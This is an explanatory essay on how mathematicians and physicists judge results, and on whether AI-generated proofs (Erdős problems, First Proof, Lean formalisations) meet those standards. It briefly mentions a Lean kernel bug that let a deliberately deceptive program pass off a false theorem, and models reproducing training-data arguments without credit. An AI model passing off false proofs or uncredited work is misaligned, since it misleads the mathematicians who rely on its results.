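# Can AI results meet the standards of expert communities? Test cases from mathematics and physics

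## How mathematicians and physicists decide that a result is acceptable

Mathematicians and theoretical physicists judge new work in public. An author posts or submits a proof or a calculation, specialists read it, and over months or years the field comes to rely on it or disregards it. A public standard is a test that specialists apply openly to any work, whether a person or a machine produced it. Since 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly large language models that write both prose and computer code, have produced many such results, including answers to some famous open problems. Do these results meet public standards, and if they do, how much can anyone learn from a verified result about the system that produced it?

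A community may ask five things of a result: that it is correct, that it proves what its author announces, that it is new, that its author credits the earlier work it relies on (attribution), and that people can understand and use it. A result can meet some of these standards and fail others. An argument can be correct but prove a weaker theorem than the one announced. A correct proof can repeat a forgotten one. An author can take the main idea of a new proof from a predecessor without mentioning them. A proof can also meet the first four standards without helping readers understand why the theorem holds. The Cambridge mathematician J. E. Littlewood had a shorter list for referees (is it new, is it correct, is it surprising?), and journals do weigh surprise or importance heavily. But importance mostly determines where a paper appears, and experts accept many unimportant theorems.

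### Written proofs and their referees

About a century ago, David Hilbert precisely defined a proof as a finite list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of logical axioms or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". Checking such a list takes patience but no insight. Mathematicians like to cite this definition when they claim absolute certainty for their subject, but Nesterov (2026) remarks in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that he knows of nobody who ever tried to submit an article that follows it.

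Mathematicians submit a written proof, an argument in ordinary mathematical prose for readers who already know the field. They leave out routine steps because a proof with every step would be too long for anyone to take in. But readers differ over what is routine, and a serious error may be in a step that the author thought too obvious to write down.

Journals send written proofs to referees, specialists who judge work for a journal, committee or benchmark. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and on more than a hundred referee reports and letters. The interviewees describe checking as slow and tedious, which may explain why a mathematics paper often has only one referee. Referees seldom read line by line. Experienced ones check the key places in an argument in detail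 and otherwise stop only at whatever looks suspicious. They rarely find a plain mistake. More often they find a gap, a step they cannot follow, and the author then fills it or, occasionally, withdraws the paper. Almost all the interviewees hold the author primarily responsible for correctness and expect the referee to vouch only that the paper is likely to be right.

Since the interviews leaned towards highly ranked journals, the checking elsewhere is probably no stricter. Referees also put far more effort into the most important results than into most papers. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, two referees spent a whole summer checking the proof and emailed him daily.

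Errors therefore reach print. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used a program to search for mistakes in more than 65,000 papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post their work, usually before it is refereed. He reports error rates of 6.1% in category theory and 11.4% in dynamical systems. Because a program identified the errors and the collection mixes refereed and unrefereed papers, the figures only roughly indicate how common mistakes are and do not measure how many referees miss. Greiffenhagen's editors would not be shocked by these rates, since they consider mistakes unavoidable and expect the community to eventually find the ones in important papers as people try to use the results.

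### The four-colour theorem and two accounts of belief

An error in a published proof can go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in the 1970s with a huge computer calculation that no referee could follow by hand, and mathematicians argued for years about whether to welcome it.

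The best-known account of mathematical belief from that period is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by three computer scientists (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). They argue that a proof is a message, and that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through what people do with that message. The author explains the idea at a colleague's blackboard. If the colleague finds it convincing, the author circulates a draft, then submits a polished version to referees. Readers who believe the published proof put it in their own terms, find other proofs, generalise the theorem and use it inside larger arguments, and each use that leads to no contradiction adds some confidence. Paul Cohen's method of forcing, introduced in set theory in the 1960s, was at first so strange that hardly anyone understood his proof. It became standard after others restated it in algebraic terms and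 linked it to familiar ideas.

De Millo and colleagues also describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each had a strong motive to find a mistake in the other's, neither could. Opinion shifted toward the American result only after a third group produced another proof of it. The story supports the paper's claim that a single proof settles less than the word "proof" suggests. It also reflects quite badly on the social process, which left two incompatible theorems standing with no way to find the error.

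They criticized program verification, the attempt to prove by long chains of formal logic that software works correctly. Nobody reads such a chain for pleasure or retells it to a friend, so they argued that it can never gain credibility gradually, and that people either believe it blindly or don't believe it. Leslie Lamport replied in *Letter to the Editor*. In his comments on that reply, he grants that they made excellent observations but says they drew the wrong conclusions about verification, partly by arguing against its most naive advocates.

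The topologist William Thurston thought the question "how do mathematicians prove theorems?" misrepresented the subject. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he asked instead how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. In his view, the dispute over Appel and Haken's proof arose mostly because people who knew the theorem was true wanted to understand why.

Thurston's best evidence is his own early career. As a young man he proved a run of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a conventional style that was hard to read. The results were correct, new and important, but within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising each other to stay out of it. He thinks newcomers stayed away because they could not follow the papers and saw no theorems left that would earn them credit, although in his view the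 field was not exhausted.

Thurston was also defending himself in his essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative work done ahead of full proofs and used his geometrization programme as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote him often forget this context. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised the essay but still insisted on "truth in advertising", meaning that authors should not present a result as proved when they have only made it plausible. Thurston did not ask for a lower standard of proof. The disagreement was about what a proof is for, and both positions come up again whenever an AI system produces a theorem that nobody yet understands.

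### Kepler's conjecture, twice

A few years after that exchange, mathematicians faced a proof that they could not verify through the social process. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. In August 1998, Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof that combined a long text with three sets of computer calculations.

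The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review went on for years, until the exhausted panel quit. The referees had found the specific assertions that they checked to be essentially correct, and their leader put their confidence at 99%, but they could not certify the whole proof. Full publication came nearly eight years after submission. Alongside it, the editors issued a policy that referees need not check the computer part of such a proof line by line and should instead examine the safeguards against error.

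Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty. In 2003 he launched a project to write the entire proof as code in proof assistants, software that checks every logical step. An international team finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. The slowest part to verify, a set of nearly a thousand inequalities, takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

To get that far the team had to decide what exactly the machine should prove. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, describe a packing as a set V of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, with any two points at least 2 apart. Their formal statement is that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a spherical container of radius r holds at most

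πr³/√18 + cr²

of the centres. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so dividing the number of centres by r³ gives the density, which is then at most π/√18 + c/r. As the container grows, c/r shrinks to zero and Kepler's bound remains. The word "density" appears nowhere in the code. A reader has to go through this little argument to see that the formal statement captures the famous one, and no software goes through it on the reader's behalf.

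Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors along the way and a more significant one in a central estimate. They also rebuilt the argument around a different way of dividing space, so although they certified the theorem, they decline to claim that the 1998 proof is free of error.

### Statements, kernels and libraries

Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant now use Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. A complete piece of Lean can be one line long:

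```lean
example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

Everything between the colon and `:=` is the formal statement, the claim written in code. The proof follows `:=`. The term `rfl`, short for reflexivity, tells Lean to compute both sides and check that they agree. Changing the 2 to a 3 makes Lean report an error.

Longer proofs use many such instructions, which Lean users call tactics, and some tactics run elaborate searches. Nobody needs to trust the tactics, because each one produces a fully detailed proof and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Lean's developers therefore say that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness. Bugs in the kernel would, and in July 2026 the developers fixed one that let a deliberately deceptive program pass off a false theorem (Lean, 2026). This is a good reason to check the same proof with several independently written kernels.

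This design partly answers the objection De Millo and colleagues raised about blind faith. The kernel of HOL Light, the main proof assistant in the Kepler project, is a few hundred lines long, and people have read it, argued about it and written their own versions. Mathematicians still come to believe a formal proof through a social process, but they examine the short program and the formal statement, while a machine checks the half million lines of the proof. Their other objection still holds, because the machine's check doesn't give mathematicians an idea they can explain to one another.

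A valid proof of the wrong statement remains possible. Lean also accepts this line:

```lean
example : (2 : Nat) - 3 = 0 := by rfl
```

`Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Lean's subtraction on them returns 0 whenever the usual answer would be negative. The proof is valid, but anyone who reads the minus sign in the usual way has misunderstood what it proves. The Lean reference manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and offers the software only as a check on validity. It also advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if their author might be malicious, so anyone who receives such code should check its statement, definitions and axioms as well as the kernel's verdict.

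*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-month project to write the main theorems of 50 recent *Annals* papers in Lean, without proofs. Experienced people reviewed every statement by hand, but AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In 7 other cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption and was false as printed. One of these theorems gives a positive number an upper bound that involves the logarithm of a quantity ℓ. The bound fails at ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is zero. The paper's authors had taken ℓ ≥ 2 for granted, as any specialist reader would. Nearly all the mistakes were this trivial, and they did no harm to the mathematics, but they show that making a formal statement match the intended theorem is a separate task in which experts make mistakes.

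Mathematicians write such statements using Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by October 2026. A proof that needs a standard inequality, for example, cites the library's version. Human experts review every addition. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure much like a journal's, in which anyone may comment, a group of experienced reviewers makes recommendations, and about 30 maintainers have the final say. Because Lean has already checked the proofs, reviewers spend their time on whether definitions are well designed, whether the documentation makes sense, and whether others will be able to build on the result.

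Mathlib's coverage also limits which theorems Lean can verify. The library lacks the basic definitions for large parts of geometry and number theory, so nobody can state theorems that depend on them in Lean. Browning and colleagues drew their 50 theorems from 207 eligible papers, starting with the theorems that are easiest to state.

Until recently, formal verification stayed at the margins of the profession because translating proofs into code took so much labour. Autoformalization, the use of AI to translate written mathematics into proof-assistant code, has removed most of that labour. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, with people stepping in whenever the system got stuck. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its AI had generated in 11 days. By comparison, formalizing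 the proof of the Kepler conjecture took 20 work-years. Line counts alone are not very informative, since pruning cut Math Inc.'s proof of a sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

Proofs are also now sometimes certified as correct before people understand them, if they ever do. By contrast, experts came to believe Wiles's proof because of its high-level ideas, as Thurston noted, long before anyone could check the details. In September 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that researchers were using Lean to time-stamp new results on the equations of fluid flow, claiming a theorem before writing it up in a form that can be explained.

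### Physics without proofs

Unlike mathematicians, theoretical physicists often knowingly use arguments that are not rigorous. They drop terms that they expect to be small, swap the order of limits without justification, and calculate with objects that have no precise mathematical definition. They consider a result credible if it reproduces known answers in special cases, or if a second calculation by another route or a numerical simulation agrees with it. The final test is experiment, because a prediction derived without error can still fail if the starting model does not describe nature.

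A referee in mathematics can in principle repeat the whole work by reading it, as Greiffenhagen notes, while a referee of an experiment has to trust that the experimenters did the laboratory work properly. Jaffe and Quinn thought other sciences had far weaker tools for establishing reliability than mathematics, and suspected that Thurston's picture of socially grounded belief suited those sciences better. This is at least partly true of theoretical physics, because much of it concerns quantities that no current experiment can measure, and acceptance then depends on independent recalculation and the judgement of a few specialists. An AI system that produces a physics formula may therefore face a looser test than one that produces a theorem, and passing that test is weaker evidence that the result is correct.

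### Three sizes of claim

The tests described so far all apply to a result, but people usually want to know about its source. People discussing AI tend to conflate three claims of very different scope. The narrowest is that a particular output is correct. A broader claim is that the system is reliable on problems of that sort. The broadest is that the system is competent in general, either at mathematics or physics as a whole or at intellectual work of any kind.

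The *Annals* dataset shows how much the two smaller claims can differ. Its makers put the 50 statements on a public leaderboard in August 2026, and by October 2 Lean had accepted proofs of 40 of them. A system from the company Axiom Math had proved all 40. Each of those proofs is correct, but Browning and colleagues point out that nobody standardised the computing budgets, the number of attempts, the human help or the access to the original papers. Reliability depends on the success rate, which is the number of correct results divided by the number of attempts, including unpublished ones. A leaderboard records only the number of correct results. The success rate also depends on whether one measures the model alone or the whole system. A model usually runs inside a harness, software that prompts it, runs it repeatedly and selects its answers, and a good harness can turn a model that is usually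 wrong into a system that publishes only correct proofs.

It can be reasonable to infer a human mathematician's general ability from one result. Thurston describes how a mathematician of average standing proves a striking theorem, immediately rises in everyone's estimation, and often goes on to do more. He attributes this partly to confidence and attention, and partly to the breakthrough itself, which usually represents a new way of thinking that can be applied to other problems. Even so, the referees in Greiffenhagen's study give authors extra trust only in areas where they have a track record, and think less of authors for sloppy or faulty papers. For most AI results of 2025 and 2026, the public has seen the successes but would need to see the failures too before extending the same trust.

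## Erdős problems: telling a new proof from a forgotten one

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). He scattered the problems through articles and letters and offered money for solving some of them, from $10 to several thousand dollars. A few became central to their fields, but many attracted little notice, and nobody kept track of which ones later papers had answered.

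In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing the Erdős problems for his own use and put the list online. Each problem has a page that marks it "open" or "solved", and since August 2025 visitors have been able to comment. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI companies soon saw that a single list of unsolved problems could serve as a benchmark.

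### What "open" meant

The first public claim was refuted within days. In October 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who was on leave at OpenAI, were using GPT-5 to search the literature for solutions to problems on Bloom's list. Sellke posted that it had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found published papers that he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post.

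Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" on his site means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Sawhney and Sellke similarly write in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that it means at least one professional has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find it. This is far weaker than the usual meaning, that nobody has solved the problem. One person cannot know the literature on a thousand questions, and a paper can settle one of them without mentioning Erdős.

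The searches were still useful because they found answers that a professional had already looked for and missed, though Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, dismissed the results as answers scraped off the internet. Weil's mistake was to present a good literature search as new mathematics.

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, made a similar mistake that winter. They were giving GPT-5.2 batches of open problems, and on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, describing it as the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

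### Problem 728

On January 4, 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The problem concerns factorials, products such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It asks how far a + b can exceed n if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)! exactly. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) explains that the question has easy answers if a and b may be very large, so some restriction is necessary. The site's users settled on a version that they thought was in the spirit of the original. The theorem says that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many triples satisfy the condition with

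C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n,

while a and b both stay between εn and (1 − ε)n, for any chosen ε between 0 and ½.

The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the excess is k. The condition then becomes that (m+k choose k) divides (2m choose m). One can test this by comparing how many times each prime p divides the two numbers. Ernst Kummer proved that p divides (2m choose m) as many times as there are carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 3 and p = 2, the sum is 11 + 11 = 110, with two carries, and (6 choose 3) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. A counting argument then shows that, for any large M, some m between M and 2M produces enough carries for every relevant prime.

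GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the argument, and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof, which confirmed that it was correct. Sothanaphan, a software engineer, translated the code into ordinary mathematics so that people could read it. To check whether the proof was new, a forum member searched the literature, and others, including Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested related work. They found theorems by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance with similar proofs. Pomerance had studied whether a single number n + k, with k fixed, divides (2n choose n), whereas the new theorem lets k grow with n and uses a more complicated divisor.

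Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt, and that to the best of his and his colleagues' knowledge the result was not in the literature. A literature search cannot establish more than that. The theorem was new, but its method was largely familiar. Pomerance soon extended his own earlier work to reach similar results, so an expert in the area could apparently have done this at any time if asked.

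A Lean check can also confirm a theorem without confirming the informal proof it started from. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), Aristotle formalized a result that ChatGPT had drafted. The researchers noticed only afterwards that a map in ChatGPT's draft lacked a property the proof needed. Puzzled, they translated the Lean proof back into prose, found that it used a different map, which worked, and rewrote the paper around it.

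Tao keeps a public page of AI contributions to these problems. It has separate categories for solutions produced by AI, literature searches and formalizations of known proofs, among others, and it notes where someone later found an earlier solution. Scientific American used that page in early 2026 to report that AI tools had helped about 100 problems be marked as solved since October. Most of that help was literature search. In many other cases models had combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a person, and in at least two a model had produced an original proof with little human input.

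### Seven hundred problems at once

Tao's page records what people choose to report, whereas a team led by Google DeepMind published its failures along with its successes. Between December 2 and 9, 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, on every problem then marked open, about 700 in all. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how the answers were checked. Aletheia's own verifier, which reviews proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly reduced these to 27, which specialists then examined closely. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended. The other 200 divided as follows.

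| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct only under an unintended reading | 50 | 25% |
| Correct on the intended question, but already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct on the intended question and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

In the last group, Aletheia fully solved problems 652 and 1051 and answered one part of 654 and one part of 1040. The team's experts thought that none of the four results would make a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of student exercises. The solution to 652 follows directly from published theorems. The best of the four results is the solution to 1051, which asks whether the sum of 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) is irrational whenever the whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < … grow fast enough. Mathematicians working with the AI later generalized this result in a full paper.

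Four of five graders accepted Aletheia's first answer to Erdős problem 1051 as a proof, but the fifth rejected it over a step that the answer presented as standard. Debate didn't resolve the disagreement, so the team published the output of another run.

Aletheia found five of the nine known solutions in the literature. It worked out the other four itself, and people later discovered that they had already been published. Problem 1089, for instance, follows from an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they were answering Erdős. The answer to Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a problem from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

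The number of apparently new solutions peaked at nine. It fell as earlier work turned up, first in the team's own search, then when outside experts saw the draft, and again after publication. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still lists five new and eight known solutions, presumably from an earlier version of the study, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) lists four new ones. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had found even these solutions years ago and never bothered to publish them.

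Searching for earlier solutions took the team longer than checking the proofs. It also raised an attribution problem the team calls "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing it. The team read Aletheia's reasoning logs for the four rediscovered solutions and saw no direct copying, but a log cannot show what a model learned in training. A Lean proof would not have helped, because Lean's kernel checks only whether each step is valid.

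The study is unusually candid, but its 13 successes in 700 problems are not a success rate for proofs. *From Solvers to Research* objects that the 13 combine new proofs with results of literature searches, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The experts also did not grade the roughly 490 problems for which no answer passed Aletheia's verifier.

### Right answers to unintended questions

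Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers did not solve the problem as intended. Sometimes Erdős or the website had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often a technical term had two legitimate meanings and Aletheia chose the wrong one. The team had not given Aletheia the conventions on Bloom's site, so some of these failures are due as much to the set-up as to the model.

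Problem 654, one of the four apparently new results, shows how much a missing condition can matter. The question is whether, given any n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must lie at almost n different distances from the others. "Almost n" here means a share of n that approaches 1 as n grows. Aletheia's answer was no. Its construction has n = 4m points, with 2m on the vertical axis at heights 3ᵏ and −3ᵏ and 2m on the horizontal axis at 2ʲ and −2ʲ, where j and k each run from 10 to m + 9.

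A circle meets a straight line at most twice, so a circle through four of these points would contain two on each axis. By a theorem of elementary geometry, multiplying the two points' distances from the origin would then give the same result on both axes. A power of 3 would therefore equal a power of 2, which is impossible with these exponents.

Any point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2ʲ and −2ʲ on the horizontal axis, so the 2m points there give only m distances. The other 2m − 1 points on the vertical axis give at most 2m − 1 more. The total is at most 3m − 1, which is less than three quarters of n.

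This fully answers the question on the website. But in papers from 1987 and 1990, Erdős posed a version in which no three points may lie on a line, which rules out the construction. Aletheia also tried this version and got it wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore count 654 as only partly solved.

Problem 124 had caused more excitement in November 2025, when Aristotle produced a Lean proof of it within hours. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, and without that hypothesis the answer follows from a known theorem. The Lean proof was valid, but it proved this easier version. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement.

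A second DeepMind team met the same difficulty in May 2026, when it announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 problems whose statements were available in Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found that the nine belong to seven distinct problems, four of which were unambiguously solved. In another of the seven, "density" can be read in three ways. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and the statement remains open under the third.

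### From obscure problems to famous ones

Bloom's site listed 1,179 problems in January 2026, 483 of them solved. By early August it listed 565 as solved and 652 as open. The increase of 82 does not measure what AI achieved, because it includes work by people and rediscovered papers, and Bloom keeps adding problems. The larger change in 2026 was in which problems AI solved. Bloom had criticized the use of his site as a benchmark, partly because many of AI's early successes were on obscure problems that could be solved with small modifications of familiar techniques.

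That spring Price gave ChatGPT problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jared Lichtman, now at Stanford, had proved a related conjecture of Erdős in his doctoral thesis and then got stuck on this one. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price knew nothing of this history. He could not check ChatGPT's answer, so he sent it to Barreto. Price and Barreto later published the result with Lichtman, Tao and others.

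On May 20 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. In 1946 he had proposed that n points in the plane have at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs exactly one unit apart, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. This means that the number of pairs grows hardly faster than n itself. The model constructed arrangements with more pairs than this bound allows, using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. In a companion paper, nine prominent mathematicians vouched for the proof and streamlined it. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Others substantially improved the result within weeks.

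Adamczewski and Bloom regard this solution, with those of problems 146 and 183, as a turning point. To see whether more would follow, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and Bloom reviewed the benchmark team's formal statements. With one attempt and $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none. Further attempts, often with larger budgets, brought its total to five. One of these was a question Erdős posed in 1931 about sets of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The powers of two up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set, and Erdős believed that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model disproved this by showing that the largest member can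 be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. According to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

An overlooked solution is much less likely for problems like these, because specialists have worked on most of them for decades. It is harder to decide whether the ideas are new. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an old method, and that experts need time to tell a significant idea from a repackaged one. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the 68 conjectures six times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the six proofs contain three distinct arguments.

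Finding anyone to do this work for lesser problems has become hard. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the training to judge a proof now post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI has written and checked, and that no human will read them.

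## First Proof: unpublished research problems graded by referees

With the Erdős problems, nobody could be sure that an answer was not already in the literature, and most failed attempts went unreported. A group of mathematicians began First Proof in February 2026 and designed it to avoid both difficulties. The organizers ask colleagues for problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. The solutions therefore cannot be in any model's training data, and the organizers know from the start what a correct answer has to contain. They test only proofs. They consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important, but know of no way to measure it.

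### February 2026: claims without referees

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions, each of which had a proof of at most five pages. The organizers encrypted the answers for about a week, then released them on February 13. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and participants discussed their answers on a message board. The organizers had no referees and gave no official scores, so the counts of solved problems came from the companies themselves.

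OpenAI at first thought that six of its internal model's ten answers were probably right. After the organizers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians, it conceded that its answer to problem 2 was wrong, which left five. Google DeepMind counted six of Aletheia's answers as correct, based on the majority view of the experts it consulted, who disagreed about problem 8. Public models did far worse than these internal efforts, according to Scientific American.

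Outsiders could not easily check how much of this the models had done without human help. OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. Other participants posted the results of long conversations between a person and a model. Some answers were nearly impossible to vet.

### June 2026: the organizers run the tests

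For the next round, the organizers registered a foundation, recruited referees and ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rules. Each system had to consist of published code that called publicly available models, which excluded Aletheia. Each system received ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return ten written proofs without human input. *Nature* called this round the first test to combine research-level problems, no leakage from training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

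The contributors had promised to show their problems to AI systems only through a service that retained no data. They tried each problem on several leading models this way, and the organizers dropped two problems. A model had immediately reduced one to a published result, and for the other, a model had found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.

Thirty specialists, three per problem, met at Harvard to judge the answers. They knew each system only by a random animal name. Two or three specialists reported on each answer and recommended one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Either of the first two counted as a pass. To separate minor from major revisions, referees asked themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone checking the fix. The organizers also told them that a comprehensible,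 correct proof could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly at ETH Zurich around GPT-5.5 Pro, passed on six problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem, passed on five, as did a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that used the same model. Momus, a Princeton harness built on a Gemini model, passed on one, after technical faults corrupted parts of its run. ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept failing, and the organizers thought it would probably have passed. This may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as six or seven. UCLA's run cost $4,799, while ChatGPT's cost $117 for the same number of passes.

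Together, the systems passed seven problems. Johannes Schmitt, of the ProofCouncil team, found that some failures occurred because no system had the one clever idea needed, while in others the plan was right but the details were incomplete. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, suspected that the unsolved problems were further from the published literature, as 王 (2026) reports in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*. She did not think they were necessarily harder.

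Referees often differed over how good an answer was, but seldom over whether it should pass. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the individual recommendations. Only one of the 39 answers, UCLA's to problem 7, received both passing and failing recommendations. This was a careful and fairly consistent examination by the standards of journal refereeing, where a paper often has only one referee.

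A few of the answers contained new mathematics. Problem 3 concerns independent random events that each happen with probability p and carry weights adding up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the events that happen have total weight at least p with probability at least p. The contributors had only a partial answer, for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, which they found by linking the question to a conjecture in combinatorics. ProofCouncil missed that link, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k, where k is at least 6. The referees thought the 2/k result was new.

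### A correct proof with a missing name

Referees also passed answers that they would not have let a colleague publish. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University and concerns the Möbius band, made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and gluing its ends together. In 2025 Schwartz proved in the *Annals* that a smooth paper band of width 1 must be longer than √3, or about 1.73, settling a conjecture that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof he replaced the paper with a strip divided into triangles. The map that places this strip in space shortens each triangle's side along the edge of the strip and lengthens its other two sides. His 2025 theorem does not cover such bands, but the lower bound is again √3. A solver had to find a new proof or adapt the old one.

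The proof of the lower bound is short once one has the main idea. Schwartz uses a topological argument to find two straight segments, P and Q, that each cross the strip from edge to edge and whose images in space are coplanar, perpendicular and disjoint. One can label them so that the image of Q lies on one side of the line through the image of P. If P leans sideways by x, its length is √(1 + x²). Cutting a band of length β along P gives a trapezoid with parallel sides of lengths β + x and β − x.

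In space, each of these two sides runs from one end of P to the other and passes through an end of Q on the way. Choose the sign of x so that the side of length β + x passes through the nearer end of Q. That side must be longer than P itself. The other side has to reach the far end of Q, more than 1 away from the line through P, and come back. Since the map shortens the sides and lengthens P and Q,

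β + x > √(1 + x²) and β − x > √(5 + x²).

The first inequality gives β > √(1 + x²) − x, a bound that falls as x grows. The second gives β > √(5 + x²) + x, a bound that rises. Both bounds equal √3 at x = −1/√3, so β is greater than √3 for every x.

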